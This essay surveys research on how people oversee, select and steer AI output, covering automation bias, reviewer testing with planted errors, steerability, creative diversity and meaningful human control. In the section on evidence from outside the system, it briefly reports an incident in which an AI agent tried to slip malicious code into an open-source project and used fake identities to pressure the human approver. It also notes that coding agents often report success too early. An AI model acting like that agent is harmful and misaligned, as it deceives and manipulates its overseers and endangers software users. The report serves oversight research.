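Many experiments have found automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Researchers distinguish errors of omission, where people miss a problem because the machine did not flag it, from errors of commission, where they follow a wrong suggestion.

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports an experiment on a simulated flight task. Some participants had a very reliable but imperfect computer that monitored the instruments and prompted them when something needed a response. The others had to watch the instruments themselves. When the computer gave no prompt for an event, the participants relying on it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it.

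Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong machine suggestions. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The suggestion was wrong for 12 of the 40 test scans. When it was right, radiologists at every level of experience picked the correct category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists picked the correct category 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and the most experienced 45%.

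In a 2025 trial, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases with diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. All the physicians had taken a course on using AI. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those physicians scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the group that received sound advice. If the errors had no effect on the other three cases, scores on the affected cases were about 24 percentage points lower. The course evidently did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether it helped.

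The people in the datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed seem to have had nearly the opposite problem. One plausible reason is that they had an answer to defend, since disagreement in that analysis means that the advice contradicted a judgement the person had already made without it. Someone who sees the machine's answer first may never form their own. Most reviewing in a production chain happens in that order, because an editor can't judge a script before it exists.

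Both mistakes also occur outside the laboratory. *Human Oversight Done Right* (Walter, 2023) cites research on British police who thought a facial recognition system was right three times as often as it was, and on American judges who commonly overruled risk scores in ways that harmed defendants. But it also cites a study in which real decision-makers overruled many of an algorithm's erroneous recommendations. Walter concludes that oversight should be kept where tests show it works, which seems more sensible than trusting it everywhere or abandoning it.

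### People and machines together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, to test whether people and AI together do better than either alone. On average, people with AI did better than people without it, but slightly worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations.

The losses came from decision tasks, such as classifying images or making forecasts. Results were significantly better for creation tasks, such as producing text or pictures, and suggested a gain. But only about a tenth of the results came from creation tasks, and the gain could have been due to chance. Combinations of people and AI also tended to gain where people were better than the AI and to lose where the AI was better. This fits the condition for overruling, since a weaker judge with the last word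 will tend to worsen a stronger one's decisions.

The experiments in the meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, so most involved much weaker AI than people use now. If the pattern holds, better AI should make losses on decision tasks more common, because fewer people will outperform the machine they are checking.

*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that how well someone works with AI is a distinct trait from how well they work alone, and that an AI's accuracy does not predict the accuracy of a person using it. So a company has to test its reviewers with the model, because it can't work out how good they will be from the model's benchmark scores and the reviewers' qualifications.

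Berger and colleagues propose a procedure, the hybrid confirmation tree, in which people don't have to judge the machine's advice. A person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie without being influenced by the AI. The researchers built these trees from recorded judgements instead of running them live. The tree beat ordinary AI advice in all ten datasets, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The gain was 8 points for the least accurate people and about 2 for the most accurate. Between 22% and 49% of cases needed the second person, depending on the dataset.

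When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, compared with 80% for people who received its advice directly. Presumably some cases mislead both people and machines. The tree still did better overall because the second person sided with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, and those were more common. By the same rough calculation as before, the tree got about 21 of the 34 disagreements right, no better than the AI alone. If accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than ignoring a right one, direct advice could be better despite its lower average accuracy.

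### Evidence from outside the system

Both people in the tree have to look at the case itself, whereas reviewers often look mainly at the machine's report on it. A piece of evidence should reassure a reviewer only to the extent that it is more likely when the output is sound than when it is faulty. Suppose 10% of a coding agent's changes are faulty, and the agent reports that all is well for 95% of its sound changes and 90% of its faulty ones. (These numbers are made up, but Tang and colleagues found that agents often report success too early, which suggests that such reports can be weak evidence.) A reviewer who reads that all is well should lower their estimate of the chance of a fault from 10% to about 9.5%. Now suppose that a test written by someone else passes 95% of the sound changes and only 30% of the faulty ones. If a change passes this test, the chance of a fault falls from 10%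 to about 3.4%.

An agent that misunderstands a task can repeat the mistake in its report on the work, just as it can in the tests it writes for its own code. Reviewers are better off checking the work against the original request, a source the agent did not supply, or a test that somebody else wrote.

Sometimes the machine tries to manipulate the reviewer. *A human in the loop depends on what the human is shown* (Neely, 2026) describes an incident in a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, which ran with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. An AI agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. A human reviewer caught the attempt. Neely infers that approvers need independent context as well as the agent's own account of what it wants to do. The incident supports this inference,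 since some of the apparent support for the change came from the fake identities.

The alternative of having the machine explain itself better has had mixed results. In the data that Berger and colleagues analysed, expert dermatologists did no better when the AI explained its advice than when it gave the advice alone. The confirmation tree, which gave them no explanation, improved accuracy by 3 points. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied AI models that audited another system's recommendations, some with planted errors, and found that longer accounts of the system's reasoning led the auditors to reject more sound work. One proposed reason is that auditors treat details they can't verify as a sign of trouble. People may react differently, but they have the same difficulty verifying a long account.

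### From a judgement to a correction

Walter describes an experiment (Biermann, Horton and Walter, 2022) in which some participants received a simple explanation of a biased algorithm that was advising them. More of them could then identify the bias, but their decisions were on average no better. Recognizing bad advice and knowing what to do instead appear to be separate skills.

In *Framing, Judging, Steering*, Apartsin and Aperstein (2026) propose a model of how judging and steering connect when someone works with generative AI. Framing is specifying the task before the AI starts, including the assumptions and what would count as a good answer. Judging is finding what is wrong with the output and deciding how far to trust it. Steering, which they define narrowly, is giving the AI corrective instructions. The person then judges the new version and may steer again.

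Proponents of the human steerer principle claim that people can steer an AI only as well as they can judge its output, because they can't ask it to correct a flaw they haven't noticed. Suppose a draft has ten flaws. A person notices seven and gives clear instructions about 80% of those, and the AI carries out 90% of the clear instructions properly. About five flaws get fixed (10 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 5). Perfect instructions and a perfectly obedient AI would raise that to seven, and only better judging could raise it further. False alarms also do damage, because if the person confidently objects to something that was right, an obedient AI will make it wrong.

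This seems mostly right, but the cap is not strict. A person who suspects a problem can ask the AI to recheck the draft for mistakes, and the AI may fix flaws that the person never saw. Apartsin and Aperstein's grading scheme would give such a vague instruction little credit, which is fair for grading the person. If the aim is a good draft, the limit is what the person and the AI can find together. The person still has to judge whether the new version is better, so their ability to spot flaws still matters.

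Nobody has yet properly tested the proposed model on people. Apartsin and Aperstein built a teaching platform around it in which students receive a plausible solution containing two to four deliberate flaws. The platform grades their judging by the flaws they find, the flaws they miss and the sound parts they wrongly flag. For the first test, a language model played 80 learners, each strong or weak at each of the three skills, and another model graded them. Making a learner strong at steering raised its steering grade by 0.43 on a scale from 1 to 3, and making it strong at judging raised the same grade by 0.27. Judging and steering grades were weakly correlated (0.25).

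That is consistent with a cap but doesn't establish one. The researchers simulated good judging by having the learner select the planted flaws, and no human had checked that those flaws were real. A more direct test would give a list of the flaws to people who are bad at judging and see whether their instructions improve. Apartsin and Aperstein have prepared a study in which human experts would re-grade 40 of the transcripts, and they want to follow it with a study of at least 200 real learners.

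Some evidence suggests that people seldom judge machine output. Apartsin and Aperstein cite a dataset of 16,851 exchanges between university students and ChatGPT, in which students explicitly checked the AI's output in about 4% of exchanges and made corrective edits in about 2.5%. Students may have checked answers without typing anything, so the true rate of checking is probably higher. The model implies that a general course in working with AI will improve people's judging less than their framing, because finding an error usually takes knowledge of the subject. For example, an editor who is excellent at questioning news scripts may not know whether a tax calculation is right.

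### Testing reviewers with planted errors

A company usually can't calculate what share of faults its reviewers catch in their everyday work, because nobody knows how many they missed. Airports can measure this for baggage screeners through threat image projection, in which software inserts images of weapons and bombs into X-ray pictures of real bags. The software records where it puts the fake threats, so it can count how many the screener catches. It then displays a message that the threat was fake, so no passenger gets into trouble.

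An organisation can do the same with machine output by slipping known errors into the review queue and removing them before release. A channel like Mirage could give a few people in each day's scripts the wrong name, for example. The results would also tell it something about the real errors. If a reviewer catches 70% of the planted errors and finds 70 real ones, then there were probably about 100 real ones, and 30 got through:

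real errors in total ≈ real errors found ÷ hit rate on planted errors

This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones and there are a fair number of them. If the reviewer catches 14 out of 20 planted errors, the true hit rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%, and the total number of real errors from about 80 to 145. If the reviewer catches 140 out of 200, the estimated total of real errors narrows to between 92 and 111.

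The test also has to include outputs without errors. Peh and colleagues point out that if only caught errors count, the easiest way to get full marks is to flag everything. They also warn that if people may use AI during the test, the AI may be able to pass alone. Suppose an AI asked to look for mistakes finds a planted error 60% of the time, and a reviewer would find half of the errors it misses. The reviewer scores 80%, mostly because of the AI. By Peh and colleagues' formula, each planted error then gives only a quarter as much information about the reviewer as it would if the AI could never find it, so the test needs about four times as many planted errors. They recommend measuring how well the AI does alone on each test item before using it.

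Planting errors can also make reviewers look better than they normally are. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that volunteers looking for tools in pictures resembling baggage X-rays missed 7% of them when half of the pictures contained a tool, but 30% when only 1% did. People who rarely find anything seem to stop looking sooner or want more evidence before they respond. Adding 200 planted errors to 10,000 outputs with 100 real faults triples the share of faulty outputs, so reviewers may be more alert during the test than after it. Planting errors all year round avoids this difference and may also keep reviewers more alert to real faults.

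Telling reviewers how their past decisions turned out could also improve their judgement. In the experiment by Biermann, Horton and Walter, this feedback helped participants recognise the algorithm's bias and make better decisions, whereas the explanation only helped them recognise the bias. Walter expects feedback to work best where the task, the algorithm and the reviewer stay the same. Companies that replace their models every few months lack that stability, and their reviewers may have to learn each new model's typical mistakes.

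Before the EU's AI Act passed, an article in The Parliament Magazine called for randomised trials of human oversight for each high-risk use, to find out whether people can use good advice and disregard bad advice. Such a trial measures whether review improves the final outcome, while planting errors measures only whether reviewers notice them. Planting errors is much cheaper and can continue while the system is in use, but it covers only the kinds of error that the people planting them have thought of. Planting copies of real errors that customers or readers reported after release partly solves this problem, because earlier reviewers missed those errors.

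## How people select and shape what machines produce

Catching errors stops faulty output from being released but doesn't improve the sound output. The simplest way to improve it is to ask the machine for several versions and keep the best. Image generators often return several pictures for each request, and a writer can ask a chatbot for ten headlines as easily as for one.

We can estimate how much this helps by assuming that the quality of a machine's outputs follows a bell curve and that each output is an independent draw from it. Someone who takes one output at random can expect average quality. The table shows how many standard deviations above average they can expect to get by choosing from several.

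| Outputs to choose from | Gain for a perfect chooser | Gain if impressions correlate 0.5 with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 |

With 16 outputs, a perfect chooser can expect something better than about 96% of what the machine makes. The last column is for someone whose impressions are only partly right. The output that impresses them most is probably good, but it probably also benefited from a mistake in their favourable impression of it. With a correlation of 0.5, they get exactly half of the perfect chooser's gain. In general:

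expected gain = correlation × best-of-N figure × spread in quality

Extra outputs help less and less. Going from 2 outputs to 4 adds 0.47, while going from 16 to 100 adds only 0.74. These gains assume that the person looks at the hundredth output as carefully as the first. If skimming 100 outputs lowers the correlation from 0.5 to 0.35, the person does no better than by choosing carefully from 16.

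Even a perfect chooser gains almost nothing if a machine's outputs are all about equally good, but selection can find something unusual if they vary a lot. *Six misconceptions about large language models* lists varied generation with human filtering as one way AI systems can depart from typical human work, contrary to the common claim that they only give back the average of the internet.

### Who sets the menu

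Picking an output also conveys little about what the person wants. One choice among 16 carries at most 4 bits of information, the same as the answers to four yes-or-no questions, and one choice among 100 carries at most 6.6 bits. A ten-word instruction could carry up to 133 bits if the writer picked each word freely from a vocabulary of 10,000. Real sentences are much more predictable and so carry less, but still far more than 4 bits. (A few choices can go further if someone generalises from them, as when researchers use a jury's answers to a sample of questions to score AI systems.)

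A person who only picks from a machine's outputs can't get anything better than the best option, and has no way to explain what is missing, so it matters who shapes the options. The person does this partly by writing the prompt. Arielli, in *On Vector Agency*, also credits the people whose work went into the training data, those who labelled and filtered it, and the designers of the model and its interface.

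Arielli gives the example of asking a model for a garden in the style of Impressionism. The model's version of Impressionism mixes many painters, some of whom influence it more than others. If Monet dominates, the pictures will tend towards water lilies and soft light unless the prompt steers them towards something else, such as Degas's moving figures. Someone who picks the best of 16 Monet-like gardens has made a real choice, but may never have considered whether they wanted Monet's style.

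### How good people are at choosing

In *Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (2025), Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues compared 50 professional visual artists, who had worked in the field for 22 years on average, with 49 laypeople of similar education. Everyone wrote prompts for the same image generator. In one task they tried to copy a reference picture, and in the other they tried to create an image as different from it as possible. Each prompt produced four variants, and the participant picked the most suitable one. Software then measured how similar the images were to the reference.

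The artists made closer copies and more divergent creative images than the laypeople, but they were no better at picking among the four variants, so their advantage seems to have come from their prompts. This is only weak evidence that a good eye doesn't help. Four images from the same prompt are often so alike that choosing well makes little difference, and an artist may care about qualities that a similarity score doesn't measure.

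*Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI* looks at artists' work outside the laboratory. After the release of the open-source image model Stable Diffusion, artists who used AI contributed new ideas faster than those who didn't because they made more pictures. Making more pictures gives an artist more chances to produce a novel one, even if each picture is no more likely to be novel than before. Neither study gives much reason to think that skill at filtering separates successful users of generative AI from the rest.

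### Getting a model to make what it can make

Sometimes a model could produce exactly what a person wants, but the person can't get it to. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) therefore distinguishes producibility, or what a model can make, from steerability, or how well people can guide it to the best output it can make.

Let X be the set of all possible outputs and S the set that a model m can produce. A reward function r gives each output a score for how well it meets a particular person's wishes. Write r\*(X) for the highest score of any possible output, r\*(S) for the highest score of any output the model can produce, and h(m, r) for the output the person ends up with. Then:

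producibility gap = r\*(X) − r\*(S)

steerability gap = r\*(S) − r(h(m, r))

The producibility gap and the steerability gap together make up the difference between the ideal output and what the person gets. Suppose someone needs clip art for a slide and would give the ideal picture a 10. If the model can make a 9 but they end up with a 5, the producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A new model that could make the ideal picture would close the producibility gap, but the person might still end up with a 5.

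The steerability gap is hard to measure when nobody knows exactly what people want, so Vafa and colleagues gave people a goal. They had a model generate an image, showed it to someone, and gave that person five attempts to prompt the same model to reproduce it. Because the model had already made the image, the producibility gap was zero, and any remaining distance from the goal was a failure of steering.

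The researchers ran this test on ten image models, with 277 people and 554 goal images. Other people rated the attempts as unsatisfactory 60% of the time and would have been very satisfied with only 10% of them. This was partly due to the models. In 54% of cases, raters thought the person's first prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from it.

More attempts did not reliably help. Raters judged the fifth attempt closer to the goal than the first in 62% of cases, where 50% would mean no progress. People's best attempts were clearly better than their first, but this usually happens with several attempts even if nobody learns anything. To estimate how much of the gain was luck, the researchers had a language model rewrite people's first prompts without seeing the goal or the images. With as many rewrites as people made, the model achieved 52% of their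 improvement, and with 20 rewrites it achieved 87%. Luck may not explain all of the model's improvement, because the researchers asked it for more detailed prompts, and adding detail may help in general.

They also tested five language models. People had to get a model to turn a news headline into a particular rewritten version, without using any words in their prompts that appeared only in that version. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt beat the first only about half the time. The word restriction makes this harder than ordinary use, in which someone who wants a particular word can type it.

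All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages are probably too pessimistic for current ones. The test also leaves out a large part of steering, because it gives people a fixed goal, so they never have to work out what they want. The distinction between what a model can produce and what people can get it to produce should stay useful for longer than the percentages. A model that could make only one picture would be perfectly steerable but almost useless. When Vafa and colleagues restricted a version of Stable Diffusion to a single random starting point, people got closer to their goals, but the model could no longer match images from other models as closely.

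### Steering with pictures and sliders

Vafa and colleagues then let people steer by choosing between images. A person wrote one prompt, and the model repeatedly showed two variations of the current image. Each time, the person chose one or kept the current image. The researchers also used a simulated user, who always picked the image closest to the goal, to train a version that adjusted the size of the variations. This version could learn, for instance, to make smaller changes after a user rejected its suggestions.

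The researchers tested these methods with 500 people, using an older Stable Diffusion model. People's last image was closer to the goal than their first 55% of the time when they rewrote prompts, 62% when they picked from variations, and 74% when they used the trained version. The average improvement with the trained version was more than twice as large as with rewriting prompts. Results were similar for geometric tile patterns, which are hard to describe in words. The researchers used the same similarity software to train the system and to score the results, which may favour the trained version, but the untrained version also did better than rewriting prompts on average.

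Choosing among three images conveys at most 1.6 bits, so people conveyed fewer than 8 bits in total. A rewritten prompt can contain far more information, but that doesn't help if the model misinterprets it or the person can't describe the change they want. The set of images also changed after every choice, so people could reach images that weren't in the first set. People who can only pick are therefore much less limited when they can pick repeatedly and each choice affects the next set of options.

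*The Steerability of Generative Models* (Bentley, 2025) calls such interfaces steering mechanisms, meaning tools that help people articulate their goals as well as reach them. With *PolyGandr* (2026), for example, a person selects a starting image, defines a direction by giving contrasting examples, such as calm and stormy seascapes, and decides how far to move in that direction. *DimSteer* (2026) automatically finds ways the style of a text could vary and turns them into sliders, which may make people aware of a quality they wouldn't have thought to ask for. Both tools have had only small trials. Sixteen people compared *DimSteer* with ordinary prompting, and one expert in cut-and-folded structures tried *PolyGandr* on an engineering problem.

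### From prompting to retraining

Arielli arranges the ways of working with an image generator in five levels, from the most passive to the most active.

| Level | What the person might do | What this lets them change |
|---|---|---|
| Bare prompt | Type "sunset" | The subject |
| Detailed prompt | Specify the subject, style and technical details | What kind of pictures are on the menu |
| Repeated selection | Generate many versions, pick one, adjust the prompt | Which version survives |
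| Editing | Mask a distorted hand and regenerate it, or retouch the picture by hand | Any part of the picture |
| Technical control | Supply a sketch for the model to follow, or retrain the model on their own work | What the model tends to produce |

More human guidance seems to improve the results. In *Stable Diffusion Models Reveal a Persisting Human–AI Gap in Visual Creativity*, 255 people rated the creativity of images by visual artists, non-artists and AI. The artists' images scored highest. AI images made with a lot of human input scored close to the non-artists' images, and those made with little human input scored lowest.

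The order of the levels is debatable. Arielli ranks repeated selection above detailed prompting, but someone who writes a precise prompt and takes the first result may have determined more of the picture than someone who types "sunset" and looks through fifty versions. The artists in the experiment by Eisenmann and colleagues, for example, gained their advantage through prompting. People also move between levels within a session. Whether any level makes someone the author of the result is a separate question.

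How much of the process a person can control often depends on the product. According to Arielli, commercial image generators usually limit people to prompting and selection, though some also let them regenerate part of a picture. Retraining generally requires an open model and considerable technical skill. *Human in the Loop for Machine Creativity* suggests that a curator could mark the outputs worth keeping and developers could use those marks in further training. The curator's choices would then help shape the outputs the model offers later. The same paper criticizes the way people presenting AI art tend to play down the curating, even when someone has chosen one image out of thousands.

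### Disturbing the output

In *Material for Thought*, Andersson and Elmqvist (2026) argue that designers have put too much effort into helping people accept or reject what AI produces. They want people to treat it as a material, as a potter treats clay. The idea comes from the philosopher Donald Schön, who described skilled work as a conversation in which the practitioner makes a move, sees how the material responds and adjusts.

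They divide this work into four activities: Shape, Observe, Stir and Select. In their writing tool, Loom, an author shapes a story by describing the setting and giving the characters goals, flaws and secrets. A separate AI agent plays each character, and the author observes as they talk to one another. If the scene becomes dull or the characters make up too quickly, the author stirs it by typing in an event, such as a power cut, that all the characters can react to. The author can try different events from the same point, compare the resulting branches side by side and select one to continue.

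Stirring is the most distinctive part of the proposal. Andersson and Elmqvist think that language models, unlike clay, drift towards agreement and tidy endings, so a story left to run becomes bland. Stirring changes the available options rather than just selecting the best of them.

The proposal is plausible but mostly untested. Andersson and Elmqvist report no trial of Loom with writers. They support the claim about drift with research on models' tendency to agree with their users (sycophancy), which is different from a tendency to make fictional characters agree with each other. They also rely on the gain that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found on creation tasks, but that gain could have been due to chance.

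There is better evidence that people remove or repurpose parts of a story more often than AI models do. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people or AI models passed short stories along a chain of planning, writing, reviewing and revising. Another AI model then classified what each contributor had done to the elements of the story. Paraphrasing made up 44% of the AI's operations. People more often removed elements (14% of their operations) or changed what they were for (8%). In one human chain, a reviser turned a draft about a young man asleep on a bench into a story about an AI's first experience of consciousness. The AI revisers mostly kept the plot and changed the wording, so a person who wants a different plot probably has to introduce it.

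### Better work that is more alike

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Evaluators found their stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable than those by writers without them, and the less creative writers gained most. But the stories written with AI ideas were more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer is better off using AI while the range of stories narrows.

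Other studies also link AI to less variety. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes an extreme case from toy design, where only 6% of ChatGPT's ideas were unique, compared with 100% of the human ones. It also cites a study of 52,000 chess players, in which AI feedback improved individuals' play while their openings became more alike. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites research in which each human essay added roughly two to eight times as much variety to a collection as each GPT-4 essay.

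How much the narrowing matters depends partly on how many works someone will choose from. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that unassisted stories have an average quality of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while AI-assisted stories have an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Someone who reads one story at random can expect a better one with AI. A perfect editor who publishes the best of four does about equally well either way, but one who publishes the best of 100 can expect a quality of 2.51 from the unassisted stories and only 1.75 from the assisted ones. If the editor's impressions correlate only 0.5 with quality, the editor can expect a better story from the unassisted group only when there are more than about 27 to choose from.

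Outputs that are alike in content can still vary in quality. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) measured the quality of product ideas by whether customers would buy the product. The AI's ideas were less varied than people's, but they were better on average and seven times as likely to be among the best 10%. A company that wants one good product has good reason to use them. The loss of variety matters more to a culture, or to a market in which every company uses the same model.

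People can restore much of the variety missing from AI drafts by reworking them. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (Jo and Raghavan, 2026) reports two randomised trials, in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote pitches for a digital camera. Half of each group could talk freely with an AI model. Most of them asked it for at least one complete draft. These drafts were very similar, and many of the stories opened with "I woke up". The AI's first drafts were on average 43% more similar to one another than the texts people finally submitted. The final texts were still more alike than those by people without AI on most measures of meaning and style.

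Jo and Raghavan also offered some participants a bonus for originality and others a bonus for technical quality. Among people using AI, the originality bonus made the camera pitches more varied but modestly lowered their technical quality. It had no statistically significant effect on the stories, which were a smaller sample. People offered the originality bonus still used the AI but copied less of its text. Story writers with this bonus spent up to 50% longer writing prompts, but variety did not increase to match, so most of the difference probably came from their own writing and editing. Participants with more AI experience tended to keep more of the AI's text.

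### Where a person adds variety

Li and colleagues compared all-human and all-AI chains, and also put people into a single role in otherwise all-AI chains. In all, 333 people contributed to 427 versions of stories. Other people rated each version's creativity, and the researchers measured diversity as one minus a story's average similarity to other stories from the same prompt.

All-AI stories scored 5.10 out of 7 for creativity and 0.19 for diversity, while all-human stories scored 4.35 and 0.53. With a person in one role, the final stories had these diversity scores:

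| The person's role | Diversity of the final stories |
|---|---|
| Reviewing drafts | 0.21 |
| Writing the first draft | 0.28 |
| Planning the story | 0.36 |
| Revising drafts | 0.40 |

Having a human reviewer made no detectable difference to diversity compared with having no person involved. Reviewers could only comment, and the AI that revised the story often did little with their comments. They also enjoyed the work less than the people who wrote drafts. Revisers added the most variety because they changed the text themselves and no AI rewrote their final revision. Human plans survived the AI's rewriting better than human drafts did, perhaps because the AI tended to keep the plot and change the wording.

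Li and colleagues recommend having people plan the stories, because this increased diversity while keeping creativity near the level of all-AI stories. They think human revision reduces creativity somewhat, but the differences in creativity between the four roles were not statistically significant. The AI was GPT-4 Turbo, an old model, and each arrangement had fewer than 30 chains. No one in the experiment chose among several AI drafts, so it doesn't test selection directly. But the results suggest that someone who can only comment on a machine's work has little influence over how varied that work is.

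### A film that discarded its first story

Selection can also be harder than the arithmetic suggests, because people get attached to what they have already made. *Redefining roles* (Spencer, 2025) follows the Bristol visual effects studio Lux Aeterna as it made *RENO*, a short science fiction film about an AI. Spencer interviewed the studio's creative director, Rob Hifle, and its creative technologist, James Pollock, at three stages of production in 2023 and 2024.

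The team began with pictures from the image generator Midjourney and built story ideas around them. The early images were abstract, which Pollock liked because they left room for interpretation. As the tools improved, the images became more polished and cinematic, and the team found it harder to treat them as rough ideas. Hifle said the pictures looked like every other science fiction film of the past decade. Pollock felt the team had been "painted into a corner", and they eventually threw away much of the story and world they had developed with AI.

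They had mixed results with language models too. Pollock asked for a fresh angle on blind faith in technology, hoping for a detail that would change how the team saw its own ideas, but usually got a list of plots. The team also had a model play Reno, the film's AI character, while a team member played the protagonist, Suki. They found its replies funny but too predictable to be much use in the story.

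The team kept AI for narrower jobs, such as research and producing starting points for people to develop. Spencer recommends that screenwriters decide in advance what role AI will play, such as researcher, co-writer or critic. This is the experience of two people at one studio, and nobody made a version of *RENO* without AI for comparison. Still, their difficulty with the later images is a reason to ask for rough sketches first, even from a model that can produce finished pictures, because people find it easier to change or throw away something that looks unfinished.

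## Who gives machine output its meaning and answers for it

Suppose an insurance company uses an AI system to read each water-damage claim file and write a 600-word report recommending whether to pay. The policy covers burst pipes but not floods. One report recommends refusing a claim because the damage came from a flood. A claims manager approves the report, and the company sends it to the customer as its decision.

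Giving meaning to that report can refer to three jobs. The first is interpreting it, for instance by taking "water entry at ground level" as a reason to think the river got in. The second is presenting it, which means sending out the queued draft as a decision. The third is answering for it if the customer shows that a pipe burst.

Different people can do these jobs, and some jobs may not get done at all. The manager can present the report without interpreting it. The customer's lawyer may interpret it more carefully than anyone at the company, but isn't to blame for it. So an argument that people must do one of these jobs may not apply to the others.

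### Whether AI takes part in making meaning

*Narrative responsibility and artificial intelligence* (Coeckelbergh, 2021) is mainly about interpretation. Coeckelbergh gives the example of a plane crash that kills more than 300 people. Investigators can find the cause and courts can decide whom to blame, but the relatives still have to make sense of what happened. People usually do this by telling a story that connects the events with the people in them and their motives. Coeckelbergh calls this task narrative responsibility. He thinks it comes from being human and isn't strictly a moral duty that others can blame us for neglecting.

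Coeckelbergh argues that AI takes part in this storytelling. A health app that tells someone when to run and what to eat shapes their day and their idea of what kind of person they are. A language model's text gives its readers something new to interpret. He therefore describes AI as a "co-narrator", but he thinks only people can complete the process. Making sense of an experience requires having experiences, and he assumes that AI has none.

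A simpler view is that only people make meaning and AI just supplies material. Someone who holds this view could accept all of Coeckelbergh's examples. A health app affects how people see themselves, but so does a bathroom scale, and hardly anyone would call a scale a co-narrator. If influencing people's interpretations is enough to take part in making meaning, a huge number of objects take part. If taking part requires experience, AI doesn't take part at all, because Coeckelbergh assumes it has none.

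This is a good objection to the word "co-narrator", but scales only give a number, whereas a language model often has to favour one reading over another. Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues (2026) go further than Coeckelbergh in *Computational hermeneutics*, arguing that generative AI "does" interpretation, though not in the way people do. They point out that cultural questions, such as whether Andy Warhol's soup cans criticise or celebrate American consumerism, often have several defensible answers. A model that writes one paragraph about the paintings has to pick a reading or find a way to present both.

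The insurance system does something similar if it summarises a plumber's ambiguous letter as evidence of a flood. The manager then reads a report that leaves out the ambiguity. Perhaps nobody understood anything until she read it, but if she believes that she does all the interpreting, she'll have little reason to go back to the letter.

Coeckelbergh's case for leaving the responsibility with people is less secure because it depends on AI not being conscious, which he assumes without argument. It also doesn't help the customer, who wants to know which person should answer for the decision. He says both that people cannot outsource sense-making and that they risk living in stories written by technology companies. The most charitable reading is that a machine can't make sense of things for them, but they can fail to do it themselves, as the manager does if she approves the report unread.

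A more practical reason to keep people answerable, whatever one thinks about consciousness, is that an AI system has no money to pay damages and no job to lose. By contrast, a customer can demand an explanation from a company and sue it if the explanation is bad, and the company can retrain or dismiss a careless manager.

### Tracking and tracing

The best-known theory of when someone is answerable for a machine's results comes from *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). The paper took the term "meaningful human control" from debates about autonomous weapons, where many people used it but nobody had explained in detail what it meant. It adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process behind it responds to reasons and is their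 own. The paper lets that process include machines and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

**Tracking** means that the system responds to the relevant human moral reasons and the relevant facts. One right answer isn't enough, because the answer also has to change when the reasons or facts do. For example, one image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies by looking for snow, since most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It did well on pictures like those, but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

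For the insurance system, tracking would require both of these to be true:

- If a flood caused the damage, the system would recommend refusing the claim.
- If a burst pipe caused the damage, the system would recommend paying it.

A system that attributes damage to flooding whenever the house is near a river may pass the first test, but it fails the second for customers who live near rivers. The company could check this by changing only the evidence about the cause in old files and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

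The reasons must be human and relevant, but they can belong to designers, lawmakers or anyone else in the chain, not only to the person who operates the system. The insurance system could therefore meet the condition by following the company's policy even when the manager disagrees with it. A system can also meet the condition while doing wrong. If the company built the system to refuse valid claims and it does so reliably, it is tracking the company's bad reasons, which makes it easier to hold the company responsible.

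**Tracing** means that the result leads back to at least one person who designed or used the system. That person must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it might have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

The same person must understand both the system's limits and their own responsibility for its use. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know the limits of a weapon but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Each group meets only half of the condition, so the result can't properly be traced to anyone.

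Responsibility can also come from an earlier choice. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but is responsible for having chosen to drink. Similarly, a pilot should check before take-off that the plane's automatic systems will let them do their duty in an emergency. If the pilot checks properly and the systems still prevent this, the responsibility may lie with the designers or inspectors the pilot had to rely on.

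### Approving a report in ten seconds

At a typical reading speed of about 240 words a minute, a claims manager who approves the 600-word report in ten seconds can have read only about 40 words, or a fifteenth of it. Neither condition depends only on how long she took, even though it seems obvious that she isn't in control.

The system may track the right reasons because its designers did their work well. The manager's approval adds nothing to this if she would have approved a wrong report just as quickly. She might still add something with a narrow check, such as comparing the amount on the report with the amount claimed, which can take under ten seconds.

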